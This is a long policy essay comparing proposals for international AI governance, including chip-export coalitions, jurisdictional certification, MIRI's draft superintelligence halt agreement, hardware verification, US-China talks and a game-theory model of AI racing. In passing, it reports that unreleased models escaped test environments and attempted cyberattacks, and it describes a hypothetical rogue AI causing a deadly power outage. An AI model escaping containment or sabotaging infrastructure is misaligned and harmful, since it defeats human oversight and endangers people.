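*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes a basic version of this enforcement from a strong one. In the basic version, each member chooses whether to restrict trade. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its law before it can receive a certificate, so a member that kept trading with a country that had failed certification would put its own certificate at risk. Sanctions usually require governments to agree to act, but these restrictions would apply unless governments agreed not to impose them. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a few key markets could start a cascade that weakens or destroys the agreement.

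The import ban would be difficult to enforce. Customs officers cannot see where the model inside a piece of software was trained, whereas an aviation authority can see which airline wants to land. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is hard to control, but they think the restrictions would be legal because world trade rules contain exceptions for safety and national security. The scheme wouldn't need a treaty. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the report, suggests that a few major players could start it.

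Belfield later combined the two ideas. An international agency would judge whether countries met its safeguards, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would let only countries that met them import large quantities of the most advanced chips. Physical chips are much easier to track than software, and he would give each one a unique identity number in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start the registry.

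### One country under both schemes

A hypothetical middle-income country has no frontier developer. Its largest data centre has 3,000 AI chips, its software companies sell AI products to customers in member states, and it buys much of its technology from China.

| | Chips for Peace | Jurisdictional certification, strong version |
|---|---|---|
| What it must legislate | Safety rules for any frontier model that companies develop or deploy there; monitoring of large cloud providers; security for chips and model weights | Licences for large models, their developers and large data centres; limits on AI trade with uncertified countries |
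| Who checks | The central organisation's experts, other members and, informally, powerful members' intelligence services | The international organisation audits the national regulator, and can inspect companies if the country asks |
| What it receives | Access to chips and models, plus a negotiated package such as subsidised models, reserved computing capacity or cash | Access to chips and members' markets, help with regulation and a share in safe AI technology |
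| What it loses by refusing | Advanced chips, large-scale cloud computing, the most dangerous models and the package of benefits | Advanced chips and other AI inputs, and its sales of AI products to members |

The safety rules would place little burden on this country under either scheme, because nobody there trains frontier models. Its 3,000-chip data centre would need a licence under certification, and the operator would have to account for its chips and report customers who train frontier models. A small government could avoid paying for a specialised inspectorate by asking the international organisation to do the technical work.

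Refusing certification is the bigger risk for the country, because it would endanger sales that its companies already make, while refusing Chips for Peace would mainly mean losing future growth. However, the strong version of certification could be much harder to accept. If China had no certificate, the country would have to restrict its AI trade with China, one of its main suppliers. The harm that joining would do to its foreign relations could easily outweigh the burden of any safety rule.

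### Conduct or regime type

A coalition can choose members by conduct, admitting any state that adopts the rules and keeps them, or by regime type, admitting only states with a certain form of government, in this case democracies. Certification tests conduct, and O'Keefe's package mostly does too. He expects democracies to form the core because they control the chip supply, but he leaves open whether to exclude other states, noting that AI's dangers may cross political divides. Amodei's coalition of June 2026 applies both tests, since members must also reject AI-powered repression.

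A coalition has more leverage if it admits countries based on their conduct rather than on whether they are democracies, because a government can usually change its AI law much more easily than its political system. The best argument for requiring members to be democracies is that their enforcement is easier to trust. In a democracy, journalists, courts and opposition parties may expose a regulator that ignores violations, while inspectors in an authoritarian state depend more on the government's word. O'Keefe says Chips for Peace probably works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith.

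Democracies do not fully meet that condition either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that AI rules frequently exempt defence and national security. The EU AI Act is the clearest example. A country could therefore receive a certificate for its civilian sector while its armed forces trained a dangerous model without outside supervision.

Under the certification scheme, China could pass every audit and still be unable to buy the best chips. Trager and colleagues say in a footnote that a certificate would probably be necessary for chip exports but not sufficient, because governments also consider other factors. If China were refused the chips, its only incentive to comply would be access to members' markets. Belfield says his agreement would at least give China a way to get the export controls loosened, but he thinks an agency of US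 allies without China is more likely, because of the general rivalry, Chinese anger at the controls and Western fears of espionage.

American policy has so far followed neither principle. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Biden administration's rule on AI exports put close allies in one group, countries under arms embargoes in another and most of the world in between. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* finds that the current American-led supply-chain group chooses members more for their capabilities. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which are not democracies, signed the group's November 2026 declaration, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

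JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a Harvard Law School response to O'Keefe, recommends inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they are not fully like-minded, because they might otherwise form a rival coalition. This makes sense for a group whose power depends on other countries needing its chips, but it could mean offering the best terms to the countries its members trust least.

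### Would members refuse to sell?

Refusing a sale costs the seller money and may hand the customer to a competitor. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment classed O'Keefe's plan as a "strategy of leverage", which uses exports to win concessions, and pointed out several practical problems. Washington might overestimate how much buyers need American technology and lose the deal. Negotiation also takes time. Microsoft complained repeatedly about waiting for licences to supply the Emirati company G42, and Emirati sources said China cited the delays as evidence of American unreliability. One industry source warned that if Washington set a chip quota for each country, the quotas would become a "trustometer" and cause offence.

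The Carnegie Endowment also expected officials to be tempted to trade chips for unrelated things, such as military bases, trade concessions or votes at the United Nations. American policy has since moved in that direction. *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, in The Indian Express, describes draft US rules from early 2026 that would have made foreign governments invest in American data centres or give security guarantees before buying 200,000 chips or more. Purchases of up to 100,000 would have required assurances between governments. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, was concerned that Washington meant to use the rules as leverage over allies. The US government also allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

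*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats these policies as steps towards a "safety-conditioned export framework". The policies show that Washington can attach conditions to chips and is willing to negotiate country by country. Some of its security demands overlap with O'Keefe's. But the United States gains money by demanding investment or a share of revenue, and it may lose a sale by insisting on a safety law. The present administration shows little interest in insisting on such laws. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's top economic official, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

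The strong version of certification is meant to remove this discretion. It might work on a small member that broke the rules, but it would be much weaker against the United States. If the United States kept selling to an uncertified country, the other members would have to withdraw US certification and restrict their own trade in American chips and models. Few governments would do that to protect a safety standard, so both schemes need a US government that is willing to lose sales.

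### Benefits that recipients can count on

To stop a state from leaving with its chips or model weights, members can offer access that they can withdraw, for example to models that run in the members' own data centres. This protects the suppliers but leaves the recipient dependent on them. A cautious government may worry that a future American president will cut off access over a trade dispute, and so value the access less than chips or weights it could keep.

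Funding is another difficulty. O'Keefe acknowledges that arms control bodies have struggled for money, and that some people in the Global South think the nuclear agency's benefits fell short of its promises. JOLT Digest says the United States would gain from sharing its best technology because this would keep China from making the same offer and building its own alliance. That is a real incentive, but it would weaken if China stopped competing or joined the agreement.

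The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends giving partner countries useful AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for their own frontier computing power. This would be cheaper than giving them chips, and it might serve them just as well for farming advice or medical diagnosis. But many governments want control as well as services. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said his country does not want to be only a consumer of technology developed elsewhere.

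The offer would be more credible if the benefits began the day a country joined and the rules made them hard to withdraw. Neither O'Keefe nor Trager and colleagues estimate what the benefits are worth, so a finance minister cannot compare them with the cost of compliance. The most concrete promise in either plan is the certification scheme's inspection service, which would save a small state money but would hardly persuade a reluctant one to join.

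### When chips come from elsewhere

O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that his plan would be much weaker if China succeeded in building its own chip industry and did not join. That industry has grown quickly since then. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, even though its manufacturer still got far fewer working chips from each wafer than its Taiwanese rival did.

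Few of these chips are available to other countries. In September 2026 Huawei said it lacked the capacity to meet Chinese demand and had no plan for a full international expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Its chips are also much slower. On one common measure of training speed, four of its Ascend 950 chips match one Nvidia H200 from 2023. The imaginary country would need 12,000 of them to replace 3,000 H200s, and the electricity to run them.

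Malaysia's government may accept that trade-off. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* reports that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei chips for a $494 million state project, even though American officials had warned that using them could violate US export rules. Huawei was also competing to build a data centre for Egypt's government. Huawei can supply a few favoured projects abroad without supplying the whole market, and a middle-income government may need only those projects.

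The threat to withhold chips is therefore strongest against states that want to train frontier models but cannot make their own chips. The Gulf states are the obvious candidates, and influencing this group would be useful for safety. The threat is weaker against countries that mainly want to run existing models, and weaker still against China, the most important outsider. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that more efficient software and the wider use of small models make access to the most advanced chips less valuable. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if frontier AI no longer needed large amounts of computing power.

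Certification should hold up better as Chinese chips improve, because a country that can make its own chips may still want to sell AI products to the United States, Europe and Japan. But the Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its V4 model for anyone to download. To enforce the import ban, members would have to stop their own companies from building products on such models, and many companies would have no other reason to give them up.

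## The draft superintelligence agreement founded by the United States and China

Chips for Peace and jurisdictional certification both weaken if a country can turn to China for chips and models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would remove that alternative by making China a founder. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published the draft in November 2025. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades.

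The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under the council would track chips, oversee training, and police research. Either country could veto the body's decisions. Other states could join the agreement without getting a seat on the council.

### The ceiling on training

Members would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to submit its code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Many existing models already exceed the ceiling, and nobody can recall the ones whose weights are public, so members would instead ban any further training of these models that uses more than 10^23 operations.

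This ceiling is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and MIRI estimates that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. The ceiling is a tenth of the threshold in Anthropic's framework, and companies could not train a model above it even if it would pass every safety test. People could still use existing models.

To enforce the ceiling, governments would need to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Members would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would also need the technical body's approval before moving any AI chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or stop making AI chips.

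MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a small hidden cluster could not do much. Better training methods would gradually let it do more. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold every year. After four years at that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^24 operations by using about 1.2 × 10^22, which 16 chips could perform in nine days.

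For this reason, members would also restrict research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, spreading training across many sites, or improving AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To enforce the restrictions, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and thinks only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development.

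### States that stay outside

MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but could not restrain anyone else, the next competitor might need a couple of years. Outsiders could also weaken the agreement without building superintelligence. In a follow-up essay, MIRI warns that researchers could move to non-member states, and that companies there could undercut competitors that have to pay for safety and monitoring.

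The first response is to make membership attractive. Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, and could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and help cover their costs. The founders would also pay for much of the early monitoring, since the expense might otherwise deter small countries with little intelligence capacity.

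Members would apply a presumption of denial to exports of AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-members. They would also ban imports of AI services developed in non-member countries and restrict raw materials for those countries' AI industries. If these measures failed, members could cut off rented computing power and access to models, and then impose broader trade sanctions and visa bans. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere in the world, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest.

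Under the draft agreement, members would need the technical body's authorisation to sell a non-member any chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, even if the chip had nothing to do with AI. Such chips are in phones, cars and ordinary servers. The clause would be little more than a tracking system if the technical body approved most sales, but withholding the chips to put pressure on a reluctant government would come close to isolating its country economically.

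The agreement's pressure would probably work better on a middle-income country than anything a coalition of democracies could apply. The country could not replace American chips with Huawei's, because China would enforce the same rules. The penalty would also end when the country joined.

Under MIRI's draft, the harshest measures apply only to a state or group that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it has signed. Except in an emergency, members would first try sanctions and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The attacking state would have to say publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

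A non-member would have made no such promise, and attacking a nuclear-armed non-member could start a war. MIRI accepts this danger because it considers a single uncontrolled superintelligence as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. A government that thinks extinction is much less likely than MIRI does would have good reason to refuse this part of the agreement, even if it supported the rest.

Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. This addresses O'Keefe's concern that a state might join to get chips and then leave with them. But the rule would be hard to enforce against the United States or China, which would have most of the chips.

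### Who should sign first

MIRI argues for starting with the United States and China because either could defeat a halt by continuing AI development alone, while together they could bring in almost every other country. Most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with one or both of them. But this leverage works only on third countries, and nothing in the draft would force either founder to sign. MIRI acknowledges that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but expects them to change their minds as they come to understand the danger.

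China would have another reason to sign. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, so joining would end most American restrictions on selling AI chips to China. The United States would keep a veto over sales of chipmaking machines. Amodei's third step, by contrast, would leave the chip controls in place during negotiations with China.

Joint authorship might also make the rules easier for Beijing to accept. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as saying that Chinese officials naturally regard American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". They would find it harder to see a trap in a limit that stopped American companies first and put Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Those same terms would make it very hard to win support for the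 agreement in Washington.

There is a reasonable case for starting with democracies instead. They already share intelligence and trust one another's courts, so they could agree on safety tests without first working out how rivals would inspect each other's most sensitive sites. They would also bargain better as a group. Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese companies control much of what Washington would be offering or withholding, and if the United States negotiated alone, Beijing could seek separate deals with their governments. MIRI's plan would require the Netherlands to refuse sales of its chipmaking machines under rules set by a council on which it had no vote. New members could join the council only if both founders agreed.

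The democracies' advantage in speed is less certain, because both their coalition and MIRI's agreement would need an American government willing to accept binding rules. The two approaches could also be combined, with democracies developing common tests and inspection equipment while Washington talked to Beijing. That would be much harder if the coalition's main purpose was to keep chips from China, because Beijing would then have reason to treat the safety rules as part of the same effort.

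### What inspectors could check

The value of signing depends largely on verification, because each side fears being the only one to keep its promise. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that nobody could verify compliance. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat and knows that the law will hold American companies to the rules.

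NIPP's argument is strong against an agreement that relies on each government to police itself, but weaker against one that puts foreign inspectors in data centres. Most of MIRI's draft is about how to do that. The main question is how large a secret project could become before others noticed. The table combines MIRI's rough judgements about finding data centres with its assumptions about chip speed.

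| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Could others find them? | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very hard | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |

A government could therefore exceed the ceiling with a site that others might never find. To exceed it a hundredfold within a few months, the government would need a site that intelligence agencies could probably locate from its size, heat and power supply. Chip tracking would limit how far a cheating government could get, at least while training methods stayed roughly the same.

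Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to check without exposing commercial or military secrets. As the data centre works, trusted hardware records a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes what the data were without revealing them. The inspected state later brings the full data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. The commitment proves that the data are the same. The other side's tests then run on the data, and only the results leave the building.

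Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce these records. Engineers could also put separate recording devices in a data centre's network. Harack and colleagues think these devices might take only several months to design and deploy, but acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale are unknown. Building new functions into the AI chips themselves would take years, and nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

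The report's findings support Sacks about the present but not about the near future. Governments cannot now verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious work. They could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common project. Detailed rules on AI weapons would remain difficult to verify even after five years, because no military wants to show a rival how its weapons work. The finding on data centres already assumes that training can be spread over many small sites and that algorithms will improve quickly, both of which make verification harder. However, it depends on governments paying for the work and letting each other inspect the hardware.

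The research ban would be harder to verify than the limit on training. A few people could work on a better algorithm using ordinary computers and little power. MIRI would rely on interviews, auditors and whistleblowers, and members would offer the whistleblowers asylum. Harack and colleagues think checks that depend on people are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. If the ban failed, better algorithms would eventually make the hidden clusters in the table much more dangerous.

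MIRI's draft would let existing models keep running because, as of August 2025, they did not seem able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. That may no longer be true. If Amodei is right that AI is now speeding up the development of better AI, inspectors would also have to check how people use existing models. MIRI warns that this monitoring could become more expensive, or even impossible, as capabilities advance.

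A more basic weakness is that China and the United States could each block surprise inspections on their own territory. A government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had approved the inspection by consensus. If one country blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on the routine monitoring of declared sites. The refusal would be a warning, but it wouldn't show what was inside the building.

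### Negotiators expect no treaty soon

Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024. They interviewed leading arms-control negotiators about a possible agreement with China and titled their analysis "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Liron Shapira that a treaty was a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also said that the technology to verify Chinese compliance with confidence did not yet exist.

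The Senate is less of an obstacle than this suggests, because not every arms-control agreement has to be a treaty. In 1972 both houses of Congress approved President Nixon's interim limits on Soviet and American missiles by joint resolution, which does not need the two-thirds majority that a treaty does. Such an agreement may be easier for a later president to abandon, which would make China less willing to give up much for it. The lack of verification technology would be a problem whatever legal form the agreement took.

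Harris, who has a reputation as a China hawk, said in July 2026 that it was starting to feel as though a treaty with China would "have to be on the table", according to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*. The brothers now expect serious negotiations to follow a disaster. In their example, a rogue AI cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and two million die, after which Trump meets Xi Jinping to demand that China stop. They want the United States to have enforcement tools ready before then.

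In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require mutual trust. Agreeing in advance would spare them from negotiating everything in the middle of a crisis, but each would still need a way to confirm that the other had braked.

### The talks after Washington and Shenzhen

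Official talks have so far produced much less than any of these plans proposes. At the first meeting devoted to AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. Seth Center, who led the American delegation, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that China sought geopolitical advantage. This casts doubt on NIPP's claim that Beijing is eager for arms control, at least for 2024. Later that year, the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

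The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Center also sees changes in China, where more researchers take the risks seriously, leaders discuss safety more openly, and capable domestic models have given the country confidence. He warns that Beijing might still treat American caution as a chance to sell its models around the world.

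The September summit in Washington produced the hotline for AI incidents but no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

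Accounts differ on what the United States and China agreed in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) says they decided to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account mentions only a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and the newspaper found no major breakthrough. The more modest account is safer to rely on, since BigGo Finance gives no details of what the guardrails would require.

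MIRI's researchers sketch six stages by which their agreement might come about:

1. The two governments issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips and studying verification.
2. They set up secure channels, disclose their most consequential AI systems and data centres to each other in confidence each year, and give notice of major training runs.
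3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the halt to work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its economic and political effects.
6. The world builds superintelligence with the safeguards developed during the halt.

The nuclear command agreement and the hotline cover small parts of the first two stages. The two countries do not yet exchange the information about data centres and training runs that the second stage requires. Exchanging it would be a much better test of their intentions than another declaration.

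Even modest progress may be slow. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the process will take at least one to two years and will not end in a single arms-control treaty. Progress is difficult partly because neither government has a suitable institution to take part. The American process for evaluating models is voluntary and incomplete, and several agencies are competing to lead it. China spreads responsibility over at least eight ministries and agencies, none of which has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

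## Salib's plan to threaten trade cuts for an AI deal

MIRI's agreement would put heavy pressure on third countries, but it works only if China and the United States both want to sign. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think China will have to be pressured to sign. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, published their article *How to Make an AI Deal With China* on October 6, 2026, after the September calls for a slowdown. By then, several unreleased models had escaped their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks.

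### A threat with a deal attached

Goldstein and Salib assume that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Throttling restricts trade without necessarily stopping it, so a government could tighten the restriction in steps and loosen it again. If China agreed to the deal, it would escape the restriction, and the United States would slow its own AI development.

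If China objects to being second forever, the obvious remedy is a better offer, so that objection alone doesn't justify threatening to cut trade. The threat is useful if the Chinese government expects American laboratories to slow down anyway, out of fear of their own systems. China could then keep developing AI while they slowed down, which would be better for it than even a fair deal. A credible trade threat would make continuing alone more expensive.

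A mutual slowdown could mean an equal speed limit or a common ceiling on capability, and a ceiling fits the premise much better. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States. If the gap is seven months and both countries halve their speed, China would need 14 months to reach today's American level, so the American lead would lengthen. Under a common ceiling, China could keep advancing until it caught up with the United States at the ceiling. The United States would still have more chips to run its models on, but China's models would be just as capable.

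Goldstein and Salib had earlier proposed offering China more generous terms. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they argued that collaborating with China was the rational American response to DeepSeek's r1, which matched OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. A month later, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) proposed that the two governments jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. A shared laboratory would keep either country from falling behind the other, but it would require far more trust than a slowdown.

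Small trade cuts would be enough of a threat if the deal asked China for only a modest slowdown in AI progress. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei believes a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" progress. If he is right, this is also true of China, so the threatened cuts would only have to outweigh a small loss.

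### Would Beijing believe it?

Beijing has good reason to doubt a threat to cut trade. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, Trump started a trade war in 2025 and backed down after China retaliated effectively, partly by restricting rare earths. The two governments then agreed a truce in Busan. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the administration afterwards held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* warned that the administration's 90-day tariff pauses were losing their credibility as leverage.

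If Washington would not risk the truce over espionage, Beijing has little reason to expect it to do so over AI safety, which matters less to President Trump. He opposes slowing AI development at home, and a threat to punish China for refusing a slowdown that the United States has also refused would not be believable. The plan therefore needs a president who wants the deal.

Washington has shown it can apply some pressure while talking to China. Treasury Secretary Bessent spent months pushing for tighter chip rules and got them hours before he left for the November summit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). On the same trip, Bessent was due to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and an emergency channel with Vice Premier He Lifeng. But the rule closed loopholes in existing controls rather than threatening a trade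 cut that China could avoid by agreeing to pace AI development. GZERO Media also thinks officials designed the rule to avoid antagonising China too much.

Michael McFaul estimates in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a sharp or complete break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. Throttling trade would cost less, which makes the threat more believable but also less painful to China. Starting with a small cut and increasing it on a published schedule would ease this tradeoff, since Washington would not have to accept the whole cost at once.

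China must also believe that the pressure will stop if it signs. The United States already restricts trade with China for many other reasons, so a Chinese official might reasonably expect the same tariff to return with a new justification. GZERO Media expects Congress to attach further export controls to the annual defence bill, and a president cannot promise to lift restrictions that only Congress can repeal. A separate measure that expires automatically when the deal takes effect would be more convincing than an addition to existing tariffs.

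The threat could remain useful after signing, as a penalty for cheating. NIPP doubts this, arguing that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to block enforcement. Trade cuts may also take months or years to hurt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between two leading AI powers, finds that restraint holds only while each country has time to answer a secret advance by the other. Trade cuts could discourage a government from planning to cheat, but they could not stop one that had already broken out of the agreement. The parties would still need inspections and the ability to resume development quickly.

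### What allies would add

McFaul also argues that the United States depends less on the Chinese economy than China depends on the global economy. This argument, often given as a reason for confidence in American leverage, supports a coalition's threat better than an American one because it concerns China's dependence on the whole world, not just on the United States. If the United States acted alone, Chinese exporters could send more of their goods to Europe, Japan and elsewhere, but they would have fewer alternative buyers if those markets also imposed restrictions.

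Adding allies also adds governments that might back out. In the joining condition set out earlier, allies raise the penalty P but may lower p, the chance that the coalition imposes it. Suppose the United States alone could impose a penalty of 20 and Beijing thinks there is a 60% chance that it would, which makes the expected penalty 12. A coalition able to impose a penalty of 50, with a 30% chance of holding together, would raise the expected penalty only to 15. China could reduce the expected penalty again by offering one ally an exemption or threatening another with retaliation.

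Allies would want something in exchange for giving up trade. Under a two-power deal, they would give it up for terms written by the United States and China, much as the Netherlands would have to withhold its chipmaking machines without a vote under MIRI's draft. If the allies had already adopted common safety standards, with the same tests and limits they were demanding of China, they could have a say in the terms, and the demand could look less like an American attempt to stay ahead.

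Few developing countries would take part. McFaul expects countries that rely on Chinese goods and investment to reject a division of the world into two economic blocs. Rhodium Group, a research firm, expects middle powers to try to build AI outside the US-China rivalry. A trade coalition would therefore consist mostly of rich democracies, and broad trade cuts by all of them would begin to resemble economic isolation.

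Pressure on that scale is dangerous. Rhodium Group warns that a cornered China would look for leverage over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. McFaul notes that China's dependence on trade gives it more to lose by invading Taiwan. Cutting much of that trade would weaken this deterrent. This is a strong reason to prefer narrow, reversible measures, and to judge the plan by whether the threat could succeed without being carried out.

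### Fear, chips and the prize for winning

Whether China would prefer a deal to holding out depends on what it thinks it could win by racing. The model by Roussel and colleagues, at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute among other institutions, gives a way to think about this. It has four parameters:

- The capability gap, Δ, measures how far the frontrunner leads. At zero the states are level.
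- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, compares a catastrophe with a safe win, which has a value of 1. C can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. When σ is low, a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

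With the 15% risk of catastrophe from racing held fixed, these parameters produce four outcomes.

| Outcome | Frontrunner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the laggard to pause | Pauses if it expects the frontrunner to pause |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

Sinha's reading of the model in The New Indian Express, that Subversion ends with more fear and not with fewer chips, goes slightly beyond the paper. Roussel and colleagues do not state the part about chips, but it follows from their equations. When the frontrunner pauses, the laggard will pause too only if

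C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

where P is the frontrunner's chance of winning if both states behave the same way. P rises with the gap. Set σ to 0.1 and W to 1, as in one of the paper's examples. If the states are level, P is 50% and the laggard pauses once C reaches about 1.6. With a gap of 0.2, P is 88% and C must reach about 3.6. Taking chips away from the laggard widens the gap, so it raises the level of fear at which the laggard would stop.

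A state far behind has little to gain from a pause. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning if it pauses and a 38% chance if it races while the frontrunner pauses. For a state level with its rival, racing raises the chance from 50% to 82%. Racing therefore roughly triples the laggard's chance but multiplies the level state's by only about 1.6.

Handing chips to the laggard could help the frontrunner or backfire, depending on C. If C is 3, halving the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 turns Subversion into Trust, which makes a joint pause possible. If C is only 2, the same change makes the frontrunner race as well. A wider gap also protects the frontrunner in a way the threshold does not capture, because a racing laggard would win only about 8% of the time at a gap of 0.4. Chip controls can therefore make a laggard that refuses a deal less dangerous, even though they also make it less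 willing to agree to one.

The model has no term for trade sanctions, but one is easy to add. The table gives the expected penalty, as a share of the value of a safe win, that would make a laggard indifferent between pausing and racing. It assumes a gap of 0.2, a σ of 0.1 and a frontrunner that pauses.

| Cost of catastrophe to the laggard (C) | Penalty needed if the winner takes all (W = 1) | Penalty needed with a smaller prize (W = 0.7) |
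|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 12% |
| 1 | 15% | 7% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | None |

A threat can therefore partly substitute for fear. But 20% of the value of winning a race to superintelligence could be far more than any trade restriction would cost, at least for a government that thinks the winner will dominate the world. A government that already fears catastrophe needs much less pressure. Sharing the benefits of AI lowers W, which reduces the necessary penalty at every level of fear. Goldstein and Salib's premise fits this result well, since a promise that China will not be permanently second is a promise to lower W.

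The extended model also partly supports Amodei. With a gap of 0.4 and both C and W at 1, the necessary penalty falls from 15% to about 4%, because a laggard that far behind would have little chance of winning the race. A large lead could make a trade threat more effective, even while making a voluntary pause less likely.

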